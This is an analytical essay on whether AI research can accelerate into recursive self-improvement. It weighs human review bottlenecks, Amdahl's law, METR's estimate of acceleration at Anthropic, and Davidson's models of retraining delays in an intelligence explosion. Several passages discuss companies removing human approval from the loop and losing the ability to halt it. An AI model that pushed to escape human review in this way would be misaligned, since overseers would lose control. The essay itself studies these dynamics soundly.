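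Forethought replies that the system doesn't need to practise every job in advance, because it can look for a better learning algorithm. The algorithm used to train a network on chess can also train one on Go, even though the chess network can't play Go. Researchers could develop a new algorithm on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, and then apply it to real jobs. Reed doubts that anyone could tell which algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems to test them on.

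For recursive self-improvement, Forethought seems to have the stronger argument. AI research happens inside AI companies, so a system that does it has quick access to the real task, and *The Goodhart Singularity* is mostly about whether automated AI research would lead to superhuman ability in other fields. But Reed told Transformer that AI research also includes skills that take real-world experience to learn, such as choosing promising questions, coordinating many projects and making chips. A system could improve quickly at the parts with fast and reliable checks, but the other parts would then limit its progress.

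Reed's objection is much harder to answer in fields like medicine. Cursor can update a model every few hours because programmers react to the model's suggestions almost at once. A company that trained a model to design treatments for Alzheimer's disease would have to wait to see whether patients got better or worse, even if it could then update the weights quickly.

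## Feedback that passes through human researchers

A training loop can't run faster than its results can be checked, and for most decisions in AI research a person still does the checking. Researchers decide which ideas to try, whether to believe the results and what goes into the next training run, while models do more and more of the work in between. Most of what AI now contributes to better AI passes through these human decisions.

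Suppose a researcher suspects that removing near-duplicate web pages from the training data would improve the next model. The researcher describes the idea to the current model, which writes the filter, trains a few small models with and without it, and reports the difference. The researcher might doubt the result and ask for another test. If the result holds up, a colleague reviews the code, and the filter goes into the next large training run along with many other changes. After that run, the researchers have a better model to write their next filter.

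Anthropic says people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else, and in about two hours Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates this would normally have taken two to three days.

### What people add, and what they cost

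People slow an improvement loop down when it has to wait for a particular person. Weco's AIDE² ran for eight days, and it would have paused every evening if an engineer had needed to read each proposed rewrite before the next one started. Cursor's frequent updates rely on programmers, but no update has to wait for any one of them.

Human researchers also limit how much feedback can pass through the loop. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as models wrote more code, and that its staff now have far more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue.

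People catch errors that an automatic check lets through. One early experiment with self-improving code produced an accuracy score of over 1,000%, which any programmer would know was wrong. But human reviewers miss errors too. When Anthropic reviewed past failures of claude.ai, it found that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible, all of which its engineers had missed. A self-improvement loop that uses both kinds of review should therefore select changes better than one that uses either alone, as long as the two make different mistakes.

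A researcher also brings in information that the loop doesn't otherwise have, such as what users complain about or which idea failed two years ago without anyone writing it up. The value of this information is hard to measure. Anthropic tried by finding 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 won 64%.

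The researchers had chosen badly at these moments, so their choices were easy to beat. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models beat it only about 20% of the time. Models can apparently correct some of a researcher's mistakes, but they would also replace many good decisions with worse ones.

The last difference is that if every change needs approval, people can stop the loop by doing nothing, whereas an automatic loop continues until someone notices a problem and steps in. This advantage depends on reviewers understanding what they approve. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, points out that if AI makes coding fast enough, researchers may no longer have time to read any of the code. They could still reject changes, but they wouldn't know which ones to reject.

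### Whether the loop runs at human speed

Zarncke's chatbot example suggested that a loop through a person can go no faster than the person reads and types. That speed still limits the number of messages, but it is a poor guide to the amount of work done, because a model can now do much more between messages.

Suppose a person needs 20 minutes to set a task and check the result. In March 2024, according to Anthropic's figures, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes, so the person would have been better off working alone. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take people about an hour and a half, or 4.5 times the 20 minutes spent on setting and checking. A year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks, or 36 times. Models succeed at tasks of these lengths only about half the time, so the real gains would be roughly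 half as large. They would still have grown about eightfold in that last year, with the person spending the same 20 minutes per task.

Twenty minutes is probably not enough to check 12 hours of work. If careful checking takes an hour, one person can get through at most 12 times as much work as before, even if the model finishes instantly. The human partner's speed sets a limit that depends on how much human time each piece of work needs.

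### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, makes this limit exact. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times faster. Take a project that used to need 100 hours. AI takes over 80 of those hours and works ten times faster, so its part now takes 8 hours. People do the other 20 hours of work at their old speed. The project takes 28 hours, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. If AI did its part instantly, the 20 human hours would remain, so the project could never be more than five times faster.

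| AI's share of the original work | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | None |

The ceiling on the overall speedup is one divided by the share of the work that people do, so it doubles each time that share halves. It limits self-improvement to a fivefold speedup only as long as people keep a fifth of the work. At these values, giving AI another tenth of the work helps more than speeding up what it already does. An AI that does 90% of the work ten times faster speeds up the whole project more than an infinitely fast AI that does 80%.

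The shares in the table are based on how long each part used to take, so one can't use companies' published figures directly. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, but writing code was only part of a researcher's job. Kwa assumes it took up half of their time. Amdahl's law would then limit the speed-up from faster coding alone to a factor of two.

Yet in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If the rest of the job were a strict bottleneck, researchers who used their time well would have no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa concludes that code can partly replace other kinds of work. For example, a researcher who used to think hard about which of five methods to test might now have a model test all five.

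Kwa estimates the gain with a standard economic formula for output, $Y = q_n^{\beta} q_o^{1-\beta}$, where $q_n$ is the amount of code, $q_o$ is the amount of everything else, and $\beta$ is the share of time that went to coding. If $\beta$ is one half and everything else is unchanged, eight times as much code makes a researcher $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times as productive. This estimate hardly changes when Kwa varies how easily code can replace other work. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

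The factor of eight is the weak point of the estimate. AI-written code may be needlessly long, and people may ask for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. Kwa gives an example familiar at METR, in which a colleague redoes all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. An earlier METR experiment suggested, very roughly, that developers with AI wrote 1.8 times as much code for similar tasks. Correcting for that would bring the estimate down to about two. Kwa settles on 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the modelling.

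Making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa applies an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that overall speed depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and computing power to the power of 0.45. The overall speed-up is then $2.83^{0.55}$, or about 1.8. For research to go twice as fast, each researcher would have to be about 3.5 times as productive.

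### What METR found at Anthropic

Estimates based on lines of code need to be checked against actual progress. The most direct attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models and the computing power used in training, and held about 15 interviews with the company's staff.

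METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

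METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable choices of analysis, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The unreleased models also matter. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi observes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump in the spring of 2026 and no lasting change in the trend.

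METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, which seemed to come from the arrival of reasoning models. A new training method can make a trend steeper even if people invent it without AI's help.

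Readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argues that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement about the most important number.

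Kwa's calculation makes the figure at least plausible. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2, so AI multiplies it by about 1.6. Kwa used lines of code instead and got about 1.8. Both estimates are rough, but neither supports the much larger numbers that employees give.

In informal polls on Slack, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treats this as very weak evidence. In an earlier METR experiment, which Kwa describes, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Even if the staff are right about their own work, the company would speed up much less because of Amdahl's law. If tasks that took 45% of the time became 12 times faster and the rest stayed the same, all the work together would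 be only 1.7 times faster.

Anthropic's AI research loop still depends on people. Its staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, not by contributing on its own. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, but saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

METR's estimate could be too high, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low if the most recent growth is faster still. In either case, Anthropic seems close to the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. Anthropic said in its August risk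 report that its models had not reached that point. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Scores can rise twice as fast because each new model brings a larger gain, which would count against premise 3 of Zarncke's argument, or because new models arrive sooner, which would count against premise 4. We can't tell which from the yearly rate of progress alone.

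### How much of the research AI does

The company figures vary widely with the kind of work they measure, and are highest where someone has already set the goal and the scoring method. With every release, Anthropic gives its new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the 52-fold speedup doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

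Claude has also led a research project, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, their method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

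Open-ended engineering is somewhere in between. Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, though another copy of Claude judged success.

Less evidence is available for other companies. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code. This is hard to compare with Anthropic's figure of more than 80%, which covers only code merged into its products and systems. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* cites a goal rather than a measurement from OpenAI, which says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside estimate that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic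 by about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later, before Mythos Preview appeared.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

If AI doubles the speed of research, research could stay at that speed or keep accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone can keep speeding up progress, with no growth in the number of researchers or the amount of computing power. Even AI that did all the research would not meet this condition if the difficulty of finding good ideas grew faster than AI's ability to find them.

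In their basic model, let $A$ be the efficiency of AI algorithms, $\dot{A}$ the rate at which researchers improve it, and $C$ the capabilities of the resulting models. Progress accelerates by itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity changes when the second rises by 1%. The first term covers the effect of past progress on new progress without help from AI. In industries from farming to semiconductors, it is well below 1 because the easy improvements come first. The second term covers the loop through AI, in which better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models help find better algorithms.

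Suppose the first term is 0.4. When algorithms become 1% better, researchers find improvements 0.4% faster. Improvements would have to come 1% faster to keep the percentage growth of $A$ from falling, so the loop through AI must supply the other 0.6%. Growth speeds up if the loop supplies more than that and slows down if it supplies less, even though AI is still contributing.

Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate with real data. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised productivity by about 9%. Over ten points, that compounds to research that is 2.4 times as productive, compared with the roughly 4 times required. The loop is therefore too weak for now, by a factor of about 1.7, but Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence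 that it has been getting stronger.

The technologist Ramez Naam has put the gap much higher, at a factor of five to ten. A few more generations of better coding agents might close a gap of 1.7, but closing a gap of ten would probably require AI to get better at parts of research that it now does badly.

There are good reasons to doubt that the gap will close. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, and cite several researchers who think that agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If so, we can infer little from their early successes about how well they will find harder improvements. A shortage of research taste, data, or computing power for experiments could also limit progress. Reed argues that even a self-sustaining loop might have limited effects outside the laboratory.

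Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through great ideas. Breakthroughs like the transformer are years apart. Between them, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, which is the kind of work Claude does well. METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and saw no evidence of one that would stop progress within 12 months, though it changed its view several times during the study and isn't confident in the result. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's nine economists, judge that the evidence for any one bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

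They also describe their estimate as very loose, and its central number, 9%, does depend on weak data, namely reports of how much AI helps engineers. METR (2026) reviewed a survey of this kind in an Anthropic risk report from February and thought the results provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. If engineers overestimate their gains, as the developers in METR's experiment did, the true figure is below 9% and the gap is larger than 1.7.

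Progress can still accelerate without a self-sustaining loop. The definition holds computing power and the number of researchers fixed, but companies don't. Kwa notes that computing power for AI triples every year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research input by about 1.6. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while AI made each researcher 3.5 times as productive, research would be about five times faster. So even if the sceptics are right about the loop, AI progress may not be slow.

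### What changes if people leave the loop

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the strength of a loop from its delay, which helps to show what would happen without people. The strength is

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

where $a$ is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of that benefit that gets through review, testing and training into the next system, and $\sigma$ is how quickly research gets harder. If $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, a gain leads to a larger gain in the next cycle. If it is below 1, the effect fades. Neither the delay nor the number of people appears in the formula, so a loop with people in it can amplify itself and a fully automatic one can fizzle out.

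Removing people would almost certainly shorten the delay, but it could raise or lower $\chi$. If good ideas are piling up because nobody has time to review them, automatic review would let more of them through, which might push $\mathcal{R}$ above 1. If people are catching errors that the automatic checks miss, then without them more of the changes that reach the next model would be useless or harmful, and $\mathcal{R}$ would fall. Anthropic's experience suggests that both are happening, since its staff can't keep up with the code but, at their best, still choose better than the models.

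Even if $\mathcal{R}$ stayed the same, a shorter delay could make a gain grow much faster. When research is fast, the gain can grow by at most a factor of $\mathcal{R}$ per cycle. With $\mathcal{R}$ at 1.5, it could grow up to 2.25-fold in a year if a cycle took six months, and up to about 130-fold if a cycle took one month. Burtsev expects research to get harder along the way, which would eventually end this growth. If $\mathcal{R}$ were 0.8, a shorter cycle would only make the gain fade sooner.

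So removing people changes the kind of loop only if it moves $\mathcal{R}$ across 1. Otherwise it only shortens the delay, though that may still be a concern if $\mathcal{R}$ is already above 1. The speed a company would gain also depends on how fast its models are. By Amdahl's law, when AI is ten times faster than people, handing over the last 1% of the work raises the speed-up from 9.2 to 10. A cautious company could easily give up that much to keep people who can stop the process by withholding approval. When AI is a thousand times faster, the same step raises the speed-up from 91 to 1,000, so the company would be far more tempted to skip the approval.

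## Whether the interval between generations limits the speed

Even a company that removed every person from its research loop would have to train its next model before using it. Suppose premise 1 is true in its strictest sense, so that nothing a model produces comes back to it within a generation, whether as notes, a better scaffold or the small weight updates that some companies now make within hours. Every improvement then has to wait for the next model. How much this slows progress depends on whether the gain from each generation is limited (premise 3) and whether the interval between generations can shrink only a little (premise 4).

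### The number of steps and their size

The interval between generations limits how many steps a company can take in a year, but not how large each step is. If a company trains four generations a year and each one halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, its training methods are 16 times as efficient after a year. If each generation instead cuts that computation to a tenth, they are 10,000 times as efficient.

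A longer interval also allows a larger improvement in each generation, because research continues while a company waits for its next model. If the company trains two generations a year instead of four, each one can use six months of findings instead of three. The company therefore loses only the extra help that the missing generations would have given its researchers, rather than half its progress.

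The interval might shrink as well. If the first takes 90 days and each later one is a fifth shorter, the intervals are 90, 72, 57.6 days and so on, and their sum is

$$90 + 90(0.8) + 90(0.8)^2 + \dots = \frac{90}{1-0.8} = 450 \text{ days}$$

however many there are. The first ten generations take 402 days and the first twenty take 445. On paper, infinitely many fit in before day 450, and if each brought even a small fixed percentage gain, improvement would be unlimited within 15 months.

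No company could keep to this schedule, since the thirty-first interval would last less than three hours. If some step always takes ten days, the intervals reach that floor after ten generations, and the company then produces about 36 generations a year rather than infinitely many in a finite time. But if each generation still doubled efficiency, the methods would become tens of billions of times as efficient every year, so a floor on the interval is reassuring only if premise 3 is also true.

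### What a delay does to growth

The loop delay, which is the time from a finding to the use of a model trained with it, measures how slow the feedback is better than the generation interval does. Suppose a company starts a training run every month, and each run takes three months plus a month of testing. A new model comes into use every month, so the generation interval is one month. But a finding made today has to wait for the next run to start, and then another four months, so the loop delay is between four and five months. If the company starts runs only twice a year, the wait for the next run can add much more to the delay. When a finding misses one run by a day, the first model trained with it reaches the company's researchers about ten months later.

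A simple equation illustrates what such a delay does. Let $A(t)$ be the efficiency of the best training methods known on day $t$, and suppose AI does all the research. The models at work on day $t$ embody the methods of $w$ days earlier. If the speed of research is proportional to how good those older methods were, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A(t-w)$$

where $k$ is the growth rate there would be without any delay. Now suppose that efficiency grows at a steady rate $x$, so that $A(t) = e^{xt}$. Substituting this into the equation gives

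$$x = k\,e^{-xw}$$

The factor $e^{-xw}$ measures how the methods inside the current models compare with the best methods now known. Faster growth leaves the models further behind the best methods, which limits that growth.

| Doubling time without delay | With a 14-day delay | With a 30-day delay | With a 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 39 days | 47 days | 72 days |
| 3 days | 9 days | 14 days | 28 days |
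| 0.3 days | 4 days | 7 days | 16 days |

A 90-day delay more than doubles the doubling time in the first row. It also takes away most of the benefit of faster research. If $k$ rises tenfold, the doubling time without a delay falls from 30 days to 3, but with the 90-day delay it falls only from 72 to 28.

Still, the delay alone does not cap the growth rate. Another tenfold rise in $k$ cuts the doubling time to 16 days, and further rises would keep shortening it. The delay stays at 90 days, but the efficiency gain per delay increases from 2.4-fold in the first row to 9-fold in the second and 52-fold in the third. Premise 4 therefore implies a speed limit only with a further assumption about $k$, which comes close to assuming premise 3.

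A fixed delay rules out ability becoming infinite on a particular date, as it does in some models of AI progress. If any new method takes at least 90 days to affect the research, the AI systems doing the next 90 days of research depend only on methods that already exist, and they can find only a finite amount in that time. The same is true of each later 90-day period, so growth could accelerate forever without ability ever becoming infinite.

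The equation is far too simple to be a forecast. It holds $k$ constant, although good ideas usually get harder to find, and it holds the delay constant, although a company could use some of the improvement in its methods to train faster.

### What retraining does to an intelligence explosion

Tom Davidson examined that last possibility in a self-described rough research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, March 2025). In a "software intelligence explosion", AI would do all the research on AI, and progress would accelerate through better software, without more chips.

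Davidson measures acceleration by how many times the efficiency of AI software must double before the pace of progress doubles. A lower number means faster acceleration. From estimates of how quickly software improvements get harder to find, Davidson puts the number at about five, though it could be as low as two or more than ten.

This figure leaves out training time. To include it, Davidson divides each cycle into two steps, one in which AI improves the software and one in which the company trains a new model with it. The pace doubles only if both steps take half as long. Five doublings of efficiency are enough to halve the research step. To halve the training step, the company needs one more doubling, which it uses to train faster instead of to make the model more capable. Methods that are twice as efficient can produce an equally good model with half the computation, and therefore in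 half the time. So the pace doubles after six doublings instead of five.

Retraining makes little difference if the pace doubles every six doublings of efficiency instead of every five. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes three months and each later one is shorter than the last by the same proportion. Adding up the doublings, as for the 90-day intervals, gives a total of about 23 months without retraining and about 27 with it. Davidson likewise finds that acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more if the explosion would otherwise be very fast. In the note's most aggressive scenario, the pace doubles with every doubling of efficiency without retraining and with every two doublings with it, so the total rises from 6 months to about 10.

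On this analysis, retraining can't turn accelerating progress into steady progress, because premise 4 is false. Each improvement in the methods can also shorten the next training run.

Davidson's second analysis, a toy model in a spreadsheet, shows a much larger slowdown. The model starts just after a company has spent 100 days training the first AI that can do all AI research. In one version, the company uses all its training computers to look for better algorithms, and each discovery improves the AI immediately. In the other, half of the computers look for better algorithms and half keep training the AI.

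In the second version, the AI's ability depends on all the training it has ever had, with each operation weighted by the efficiency of the methods used at the time. After 60 days, each new operation counts as much as four of the original ones. But the total has grown only 1.6-fold, because the first 100 days of training still make up most of it. The newer, better training dominates only later.

The table shows how many months pass in the model before ability becomes infinite. Of course, real progress would reach some other limit first.

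| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With 100-day training runs, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and with 30-day runs it takes about twice as long. Davidson concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely, unless training runs have already shortened to a month or less, or AI can improve a great deal without retraining.

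The two analyses find different slowdowns because they assume different training run lengths once progress is fast. In the first, runs get shorter as progress speeds up, so they are already short when the explosion becomes fast. In the spreadsheet, software is already improving about ten times as fast as it was in 2025, but the latest training run still took 100 days. That could happen if a company automated its research suddenly, before it had any reason to shorten its runs. If automation is gradual, the first analysis's smaller slowdown is more realistic. AI's share of the work at Anthropic has increased gradually, which is some evidence for the gradual case, though it doesn't show that Anthropic has shortened its runs.

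In the spreadsheet, the version with retraining also has only half as many computers for research, so some of the slowdown would remain even if training took no time.

Despite the note's title, the spreadsheet doesn't model retraining from scratch. The company keeps adding to the same AI, so it has a slightly better researcher every day. A company that wanted a completely new design would have to start over, and would get no benefit until the new model caught up with the old one. But the new run would use the best methods from its first day. If those methods were four times as efficient, the company could match the original 100-day run in 25 days on the same computers. So the spreadsheet might overstate or understate the delay, depending on how often the best ideas need a fresh start. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, has built a version that retrains from scratch.

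Neither analysis includes improvements that work without new training, such as better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways to run the same model. Premise 1 would justify leaving them out, but it is false, so these improvements could make a real explosion faster than the spreadsheet suggests. Davidson thinks they might allow a very fast explosion without retraining from scratch.

The assumption that halving the computation halves the training time could understate the delay from retraining. It holds only if the company can keep all its chips busy. Training is a long series of updates to the weights, each of which starts from the result of the one before. A method that needs half as many updates should take about half as long, but one that only reduces the work in each update might save a lot of electricity and very little time. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion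 much more if companies can't spread the work over enough chips.

### How long training takes in 2026

When Davidson wrote, training a leading model took about three months, and each company released a major new model every one to two years. The largest training runs don't seem to have become shorter since then. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a collection of brief LessWrong posts, reports outside estimates of three to four months.

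Training can be made faster. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. The total speed-up was 33-fold, or about five doublings, and all of it went into shorter training because the rules fix the model's quality. Companies have mostly used better methods to get better models instead. If research by AI made time more valuable to them, they could choose shorter training, though methods that work on a tiny model may not help as much on a huge one.

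Recent figures on training computation suggest there is room for this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal") that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and that many took far fewer.

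Suppose a company used 100,000 chips, each of which did $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for chips that were new in 2023. It could do $10^{26}$ operations in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^5 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds}$$

or 29 days. A model that needed a tenth as much would take three days. This is only a rough calculation, and it assumes that the work divides neatly among the chips. But it suggests that a company could train many of its current models within a month if it gave them enough of its computers. Davidson's spreadsheet assumes a first run of $10^{29}$ operations, at least a thousand times as many. If AI can take over AI research with much less training than that, the column for 30-day runs may be a better guide than the one for 100-day runs.

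New models already come out much more often than every three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an analysis by the research group Epoch AI of which model led its capabilities index. GPT-4 led for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

The lead often passed from one company to another, so seven weeks is not the generation interval of any one company. The steps also got smaller as they became more frequent, so a count of releases overstates the acceleration.

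Many releases don't involve a new pre-training run. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, a blogger named Shrivu estimated when each model's training data ended by giving it multiple-choice questions about events on particular days. The data for Claude Opus 4.7 and the Claude models after it, including Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, all seemed to end around the end of December 2025. Shrivu infers that these models come from a single pre-training run and differ mainly in their post-training. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models seemed to come from a different run than GPT-5.5, with data up to about late February 2026. These are guesses from the outside, and a shared cutoff could also mean that a company used the same data in more than one pre-training run.

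Shrivu also found traces of the slow path that Zarncke mentioned, by which a model's outputs end up in its successor's training data. When pressed to say who they are, older Claude models often named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and more recent ones named Sonnet 4.5, probably because conversations with those models got into later training data. Sonnet 5 also regularly identified itself as GPT-4, so text from a rival's model may keep getting into training data for years.

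### Gains without a new pre-training run

The data that Anthropic and OpenAI published in late 2026 show that models can improve much without new pre-training. If they couldn't, the pace of pre-training would limit the pace of improvement.

Both companies reported pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training. For each token in a text that the model hasn't seen, one takes the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is

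$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. OpenAI reports a loss of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the right token. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to about 40%.

IT之家 lists losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. OpenAI's later o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137.

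The extra ability came mostly from reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi makes the same point about a longer period. In the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's pre-training loss hardly improved, and nearly all the progress came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. If a generation means a new and better pre-trained model, OpenAI had almost no new generations in that time, but its models still improved greatly.

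Post-training may not be able to keep adding ability without better pre-training, which would support the speed limit, but nobody knows where post-training stops helping. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could then help build still better systems without a lower pre-training loss.

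It therefore makes more sense to count a release with substantial new post-training as a generation. By that count, the interval at the leading companies is now weeks or a few months, which makes premise 4 doubtful even if the big pre-training runs don't get any shorter.

### The sudden improvement in pre-training

Progress in pre-training itself sped up in 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on the company's private code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

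Lowering the loss by 0.15 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but takes about one year at the later rate. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and expects further surprising abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If the later rate continued, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months.

Recursive self-improvement could explain this, but there is a more ordinary explanation. gw points out that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the company's model Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Before that, OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pre-training for two years. OpenAI may therefore have fixed the problem, applied two years of findings by human researchers, and then used computers it had been unable to use well. gw doesn't claim this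 is definitely right, but thinks it should be the default explanation.

OpenAI mostly agrees. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. AI has, however, made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. Pachocki also thinks AI could conceivably bring a rapid succession of fundamental advances in pre-training as early as 2027. That would be strong evidence against premise 3, which the 2026 figures do not yet provide.

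The curve may also be partly an artefact. thezvi relays a concern that the figures may not correct for the change GPT-4o brought in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that the test data are limited. thezvi doubts that this explains the pattern. A loss can also understate progress near the end of the scale, because an unknown amount of the text is unpredictable.

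If gw is right, OpenAI's long wait for a much better pre-trained model made the next step larger, because research continued in the meantime and two years of findings then arrived in a few months. Larsen and colleagues expect the same effect if companies agree to stop lowering their losses but keep looking for better algorithms. Unused improvements would pile up, and a company that returned to training could catch up quickly, perhaps almost to where it would have been without the agreement.

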